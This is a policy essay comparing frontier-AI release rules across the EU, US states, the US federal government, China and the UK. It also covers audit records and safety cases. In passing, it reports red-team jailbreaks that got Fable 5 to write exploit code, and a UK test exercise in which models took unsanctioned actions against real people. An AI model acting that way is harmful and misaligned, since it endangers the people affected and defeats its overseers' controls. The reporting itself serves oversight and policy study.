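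The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois name only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't appear to face these fines if they fail to.

### The ban that New York removed

None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a model above some level of risk, though New York's original bill would have. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

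The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. More importantly, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction ordering a company to stop offering a model. The bill also required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It counted the theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

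Industry groups opposed New York's frontier model bill. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their products. It predicted that the law would discourage open-source development and that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text, including the ban, and replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York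 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the fines to a tenth of their original size.

The original law was written to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, or about March 19. New York may therefore have had a formal ban on unreasonably risky releases for eight days.

A year earlier, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then convened the expert group whose report led to SB 53.

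Under the amended New York law, from 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois has the same rule. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Neither state assesses how dangerous the model is before accepting the statement.

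### One model under four regimes

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's Code and has never planned a model above the EU's threshold. On January 4, 2027, it approves and starts its first training run above 10^26 FLOP. On June 1, it launches the finished model as an online service in Europe and all three states. The table shows what the company must do, assuming Congress doesn't override the state laws in the meantime.

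| Due in 2027 | Document | Required by | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Framework | California | Public |
| January 18 | Notice that the model will pass the compute threshold | EU | European Commission |
| February 15 | Approved framework, with access for the AI Office within five business days | EU | AI Office |
| Before launch | Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | State agencies |
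| By June 1 | Framework | New York | Public |
| By June 1 | Transparency report | California, New York, probably Illinois | Public |
| By June 1 | Model Report, or an interim version | EU | AI Office |
| June 22 | Full Model Report, if delayed | EU | AI Office |
| Every three months | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | State agencies |

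The company can use one framework for California and New York, and one transparency report for those two states and Illinois. The Illinois act appears to require the report from 2027, but the law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, reads both the reporting and the audit duties as starting in 2028. The report's start date in Illinois matters little to this company, which has to publish the report for California anyway.

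No authority has to approve any of these documents before the launch. The AI Office decides only whether the company may deliver the full Model Report late, and New York and Illinois decide only whether to accept a different schedule for the internal-use summaries.

Now suppose tests in May show the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and testers easily get past its safeguards. If the company judges the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to hold back the model or restrict access until better safeguards make the risk acceptable. If the company launches anyway, the Commission can fine it under the AI Act up to 3% of turnover, or about $60 million.

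In California and New York, whether the company can legally release such a model depends on what its framework promises. If the framework says the company will withhold the model, releasing it is a violation that could cost $1 million in each state. If the framework promises only to assess the risk and publish the reasoning, the company can release the model as long as it does both. Illinois would have no framework to enforce until 2028.

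### Can disclosure hold a company to its promises?

Supporters think the state laws are a real improvement on voluntary policies. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the law turns companies' voluntary commitments into legal ones, so that every large developer has the same basic duties and is accountable for them. Before 2026, a company that quietly broke its own policy mostly risked bad publicity, but now it also risks a lawsuit.

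Another reason to start with disclosure, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that AI changes so fast that a detailed standard could soon be useless, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state can let them design their own protections, require them to disclose the evidence, and use what it learns to write better rules.

Critics reply that a company can comply by promising very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred New York's original bill because it would have given people recourse against companies that fail to protect them. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, also wants to let federal agencies set minimum safety standards, based partly on the best practices companies already follow.

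The critics are right about how the laws work. Two companies could have equally capable models that each complete 20% of the steps in a test of weapons-related work. If one company has promised to withhold any model that scores above 10%, and the other any model above 30%, only the first would break the law by releasing its model. The stricter company carries more legal risk, which gives it a reason to make its next promise looser or vaguer. xAI's statement that it "may utilize" its thresholds is vague enough that it would be hard to enforce in any court.

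A company can also change the commitments in its framework, and the state laws give it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It appears the company could raise its threshold, release a model the next day and disclose the change almost a month later. It would still have to publish its risk assessment at launch and avoid misleading statements, so the change might be hard to hide. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would close this gap with little added burden.

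AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code's risk tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. Companies still choose the tiers, but they must justify them to the AI Office, keep a safety margin and use methods that are at least state of the art. The Commission can challenge a company whose tiers are much weaker than other companies'. These rules make the EU's approach stronger than the US states', provided the AI Office has enough skilled staff to dispute a developer's reasoning.

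A ban on unreasonable risk would have applied to both companies in the example, whatever they had promised. A court would have to decide what risk is unreasonable, which is difficult when, as the debate over risk scores showed, experts may disagree tenfold about the probability of a catastrophe. But courts already decide whether companies in other industries have taken reasonable care, often by comparing them with careful competitors. The frameworks and reports that AI companies now have to publish would give a court much of the material for that comparison, so disclosure laws could make a later ban easier to apply.

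## Can a government stop a release?

Some governments can. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two AI models worldwide within hours. China can refuse to register a service that a company wants to offer to the public, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a model. UK AISI tests models with the developer's agreement and has no power to block a release.

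The US government's power to stop a release is the hardest to define. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to technology, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

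The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to partners, but news reports often describe them as the period before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, wrote of early access "for 30 days prior to publication". The difference could nearly double the public's wait. Suppose a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses all 30 days. Partners get the model on October 1. If they have it to themselves for four weeks, the public gets it on October 29, 58 days after the handover. The common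 misreading would allow public release on October 1. The order sets no minimum for the partners' period, so a developer could also keep it very short.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer covers only Section 3, and a later clause preserves all the powers that other laws give federal agencies. The order therefore doesn't create a licence, but it also doesn't prevent an agency from using its existing powers against a release.

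The Congressional Research Service raises two practical concerns. The order comes with no new money, so it is unclear who will pay for the work. It could also gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, which would make those systems a target for attackers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs the order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
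| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| August 3 | A White House official says the voluntary framework is complete |
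| October 30 | The government withholds all the records it found about the framework |

### The suspension of Fable 5

The government was apparently already familiar with Fable 5 when it acted. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had worked with the government to test the model before release and that the government had approved it.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The deadline was 90 minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government records.

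The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor, since much weaker models could write the same exploit.

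Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another reason from Axios. An unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the real aim, no improvement to Fable 5's safeguards would have satisfied the government.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a letter of June 26 that let organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without an export licence. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he referred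 to a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who should not have it.

Anthropic made other concessions besides the new classifier described earlier. It promised designated government partners early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research.

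Anthropic reported that CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, judged both the old and the new safeguards favourably. This is awkward for the department because CAISI's view of the original safeguards undercuts the reason for the suspension. The government has not named the organisations in the annex or explained how it chose them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI spent a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government before launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20.

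The request came from a general concern about how much the newest models had improved at cyber tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Axios mentions a jailbreak or other incident that prompted it. Based on its own tests, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below its "Critical" threshold.

OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. But it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

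CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*). A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

OpenAI delayed general sales of the model by 13 days and let the government vet its first customers. The public does not know who those customers were, why the government accepted them, or what test result would have extended the delay. No published standard at the time specified such a result.

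### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

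Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

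Reviewing a nearly finished model lets the government test what customers will get. But it leaves little time to fix a serious problem, and it comes too late to affect how the company used earlier versions internally. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that the developer's own staff might be restricted from using the model. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which other proposals often leave out.

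The definition excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. A developer planning to publish a powerful model's weights would fall outside it, even though publication is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The definition also omits the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most. Officials told companies that the definition might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

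It is unclear how many companies take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

### What the records request produced

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on August 7, and sued on September 1. It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the partners and the legal authority for the programme, not the classified benchmark. The government agreed to a narrower request in September but produced none of the documents.

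Its reply of October 30 does at least describe what exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of 30 records, which total 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
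| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The index contradicts part of an earlier White House statement. In August, an official said the framework was unclassified, but added that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government now withholds it partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Perhaps officials classified it after August, or the first official spoke imprecisely.

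The 28 messages show that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September, after the two interventions in June, so the government has continued to help decide who gets a model first. When asked for the legal authority, the government cited the draft executive order, which it is also withholding. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could keep its attack tests secret and still publish a compute or capability screen, so developers know whether a review applies to them. This seems right, because seeing a test could help a developer game it, while knowing the deadline, the reviewing agency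 or the rules for choosing partners would not.

### Do export controls fit an AI model?

The Commerce Department based its letter to Anthropic on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations implementing that law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

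Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis plausible, but its strength depends on what exactly counts as the export.

Export control law fits the model's weights best, because they are technology that someone could carry abroad. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

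The government could instead treat certain answers as the export. Its rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks, so a working exploit might qualify. A recipe or a history essay would not, so this theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters can't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could.

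The broadest theory is that any remote use of the model by a foreigner is an export. It is also the weakest, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

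The export control on Fable 5 cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans the same day. As companies add identity checks for their less restricted models, the government will be less able to use export controls to shut down a model completely.

A court might also consider free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of open models or access to hosted ones would be a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it happens. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, though Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves.

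### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on both the left and right say the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation recalls predicting this when the order appeared and considers the events of June proof. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

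The administration replies that its order forbids reading Section 3 as a licensing requirement, and that companies can choose whether to take part. According to Sacks, the export control was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to address a specific danger. On this view, the Fable 5 case was an emergency measure and the GPT-5.6 case was cooperation.

The legal point is correct. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a general permit system, because that would take a statute. But a company deciding whether to accept a request cares about what will happen if it refuses. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and Fable 5 spent 19 days offline. Suppose a day offline does twice as much harm to the company as a day of delay, since customers have already built products on the model. Accepting the request then does 13 units of harm,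 while refusing does 38 if the government retaliates and none if it doesn't. Accepting is the better choice if the company thinks the chance of retaliation is above 34%, which was easy to believe after June 12.

The critics therefore seem right about June and July. In one way the arrangement was worse for companies than a licence, which normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Whether the same is true under the August framework depends on terms the government won't release.

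### The worry about favouritism

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months before the suspension. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

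This looks like punishment, but the evidence is mixed. Two weeks later the administration restricted OpenAI too, although more gently and before the launch. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A government that acts on unpublished criteria can't easily prove that its motive was good.

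The choice of trusted partners is another opening for favouritism. Protect Democracy worries that the government could grant early access based on influence or political loyalty. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which one party's national committee gets a new model before an election and the other's does not. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But the large companies invited to the White House already have a more ordinary advantage, because they know the rules and others don't. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview.

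Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warned that governing AI without accountability would probably lose the public's trust. Five Democratic senators had already asked how the White House evaluates models and why it had imposed controls on Anthropic, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Publishing the partners' names after each launch would address much of this concern. The government treats the names as confidential business information because companies supplied them as customer lists, but Anthropic named many of its Glasswing partners without apparent harm.

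### China's registration system

China, unlike the United States, legally requires AI services to pass a check before launch, with published pass marks. The provider submits the security assessment described earlier to the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A service that doesn't pass can't legally open to the public.

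The current national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The provider builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and grades the model's responses.

| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
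| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row allows the model to wrongly refuse at most 15 questions in a sample of 300, which discourages a provider from trying to pass by making the model refuse everything. Few Western company policies contain a limit like this, although overblocking is one of the main drawbacks of their safeguards.

The standard covers 31 risks. Most concern what the model might say: content that threatens the political system or national unity, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list includes terrorism and violence, so the refusal test may cover blunt requests for help with a weapon. But the standard sets no threshold for the ability to find software flaws or assist with biology. It also tests the public version of the model with its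 safeguards on, so it does not show what a user could get from the model after a jailbreak.

An overall pass rate can also hide a severe failure. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sampled questions concern weapons or hacking, and the model gives a dangerous answer to all 20 but handles the other 980 perfectly. It scores 98%, well above the required 90%. A pass mark makes sense for harms that are individually small, such as an offensive remark, but not when a single bad answer could do serious harm.

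A 2024 Chinese technical document, on which the standard builds, told providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks. China's system has clearer power to stop a release than the American one, but mainly for reasons other than dual-use capability. It also appears not to cover a developer that only publishes weights and doesn't run a public service in China.

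### British testing and the American request

The United Kingdom relies on access instead of legal power. Developers let UK AISI test their models because they value its expertise and want a good relationship with the government. This access can be extensive. For example, the institute ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber classifiers switched off in the exercise where the models took unsanctioned actions against real people. If the institute finds something alarming before a launch, it can warn the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do.

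This arrangement now depends partly on the US government. City AM reported in September 2026 that the United States had asked for its agencies to see new models first. The request is consistent with the order's wording, which gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and the UK did not respond to its questions (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as unresolved.

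The UK would have less time to test. If a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch and American agencies have exclusive access for the first 30, UK AISI has 15 days instead of 45. British testers have found problems that others missed. For example, they made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test. With less time, they would be more likely to find such problems only after the model is public. Simultaneous testing by both governments would also give the developer two independent results to compare, and rushed tests done one after the other would do this less well.

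### Bills that would create a power to block

Just before the government used export controls on Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky (quoted in Rozenshtein). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Several proposals in Congress would write federal oversight of frontier models into law, but they differ over who should decide and on what evidence. None had been enacted by early December 2026.

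The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that the job belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The executive order instead has the head of an intelligence agency decide which models count. A civilian agency could publish more of its reasoning, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge how useful a model would be to a skilled attacker.

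The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the issues the interventions raised. It proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A time limit would suit cases like Fable 5. If an order lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, the government could still act on a frightening report over a weekend, but would soon have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration.

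Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher bar, letting the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law because the wording was "not precise enough".

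Under that standard, the government would almost certainly have lost the Fable 5 case, since weaker public models could write the same exploit. That may be the right result, but requiring "imminent" harm would also allow the release of more dangerous models. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that its safeguards fail easily. The potential harm is catastrophic, but the government may not know of anyone who is about to attempt it. A judge could reasonably find the risk serious but not imminent, and the release would go ahead. A standard based on the likelihood and severity of harm over the following year would handle this case better, although courts would then have to deal with the uncertain risk estimates discussed earlier.

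Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go furthest in the other direction. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover existing systems. Because the bill would stop development as well as release, the government would not have to show that a particular launch was dangerous. The bill is poorly targeted at dual-use capabilities, because a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology without coming near superintelligence.

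Other proposals would require evidence from developers without necessarily giving officials a veto. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would introduce transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. Google has reportedly proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits. OpenAI wants national standards to replace differing state laws.

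Open models pose a further problem for the proposals, because a power to block a release is nearly useless once the weights are public. A statute would have to require notice before publication to have any effect on them. The August framework leaves open models out, and a bill that does the same will let the government stop only the releases that a developer could have reversed itself. A bill that covers them will have to overcome opposition from Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, which object to early restrictions and say that open models strengthen competition and cyber defence.

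## What records show that a gate was passed, and who checks them?

A court or regulator that wants to challenge a release has to find out what the developer knew when it made the decision. Most of that evidence is in the developer's own files. Audit readiness means that those files are complete enough for an outsider to check the decision. The EU's Code of Practice and the three American state laws each require some of these documents, but none of them appears to define the term.

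Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state a test's purpose, method, uncertainty and limits, and the exact configuration of the model. These details are enough to judge a test, but an auditor reviewing a release also needs to know which threshold the developer applied, what safeguards it added, who made the decision and who disagreed.

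### A sample record

The table shows an example of such a record for an invented model, Alder 3, which its developer plans to offer to the public as an online service.

| Item | Entry for Alder 3 | What an auditor can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final weights of February 2, 2027, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
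| Trigger | Public launch planned for March 1 | Whether the tests came early enough |
| Tests and elicitation | 40 attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, classifiers off, 50 million tokens per attempt, prompts attached | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Raw results | 6 successes in 40, or 15% (95% confidence interval 6% to 30%), with logs of every attempt | Whether the score is correct, and how precise it is |
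| Threshold | Set in October 2026: strong safeguards if the top of the interval reaches 25% | Whether the developer fitted the threshold to the result |
| Safeguards | Classifier that stopped 582 of 600 test attacks; identity checks for users who write exploits | Whether the protections work |
| Remaining risk | Low; the main worry is attackers who split a task across accounts | What risk the developer accepted |
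| Decision | Release as a hosted service, without publishing the weights | Whether the developer did what it decided |
| Signatories | Chief executive and head of safety, February 24 | Whether the people who decided had the authority |
| Dissent | One evaluator wanted 400 attempts and a two-week delay; the chief executive refused because the strong safeguards were already in place | Whether the decision-makers heard the objection |
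| Conditions for retesting | A new tool, a larger token budget, a universal jailbreak, or six months | When the decision stops being valid |

If the record gave only the 15% success rate and left out the number of attempts, an auditor could not apply the threshold to check the decision. Both 6 successes in 40 attempts and 60 in 400 give a rate of 15%. With 40 attempts, the interval reaches 30%, so the model needs strong safeguards. With 400, it runs only from 12% to 19%, so the model doesn't need them.

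The records also need to show which version of the model was tested. A fingerprint can identify it, because this short code is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters the file. Without one, a reviewer couldn't tell if the developer had tested the weights of January 15 and then trained the model for two more weeks. The logs would be accurate, but they would describe an earlier version.

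*MERCI Cards* (2026) gives a real example of a missing threshold. Its researchers evaluated a system that writes reports on statistical results. The system averaged 0.92 across the qualities they scored, but they had set no minimum for each quality in advance. It would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two qualities, which the average alone does not show. Their card lists the missing minimums as a finding and does not record a release.

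### The documents compared

Developers spread this information over several documents, written for different readers.

| Document | Who sees it | What the developer may remove | How long it must keep the record | When it must update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Whatever it likes, unless the card also serves as a legally required report | No general rule | Usually a new card with each major model |
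| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public sees a redacted version; the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, at least 200 employees and some reviewers see more | Information the company considers too sensitive to publish | No general rule | Every three to six months |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if necessary | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | At least 10 years after launch for the main supporting documents | After material changes, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
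| State transparency report | The public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Five years for the unredacted information | With each new or substantially modified model |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | A state agency | The laws provide for confidential filing instead | No separate period in California's law | Every three months by default |

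The EU's Model Report comes closest to the sample record because it must include both the test results and the case for accepting the remaining risk, but few people read it. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and said it needed many more exceptionally qualified people.

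Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes its coverage of unreleased models, so it can document risks from internal use that might not appear in a system card.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. California has the same rule. In both states, the rule covers only what a developer removes from a published document, so Alder's developer could publish the 15% figure, delete the logs of all 40 attempts and apparently still comply. New York's original bill would have closed this gap by requiring repeatable tests.

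Logs are hard to reconstruct later. The Code warns that relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. It also requires a changelog for each company's safety framework, with a version number, a date and the reasons for each change. An auditor can use it to see which threshold applied on the day of a decision.

### Scoring the published reports

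*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Its 28 criteria are in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and interpretation of the results. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to score a published report.

Under some criteria, developers should disclose details that companies rarely discuss: what result would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

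In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. McCaslin had led the work on the standard.

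The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot by copying one another.

None of the reports met the other seven. They lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. An outsider could see the scores but not tell how hard the testers had tried or what score would have worried the company.

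A detail missing from OpenAI's report on o3 hid the model's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this later advice, but a warning that the easier version might be near its limit would have helped readers.

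The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and companies have published many more since. The three were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. A high STREAM score would show that a developer described its tests well, but the tests could still be poor.

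### Safety cases

Developers can write a safety case to explain why a release is safe enough, since even a complete set of results doesn't show this. Google DeepMind promises to write one before a broad release. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

For Alder 3, the main claim might be that the hosted service will add little to cybercrime. Three smaller claims could support it: the classifier stops nearly all serious misuse, staff would find and fix a new jailbreak within days, and attackers could do little damage before the fix. The argument works only if all three are true. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only 0.9^3, or about 73%, confident that all three are true.

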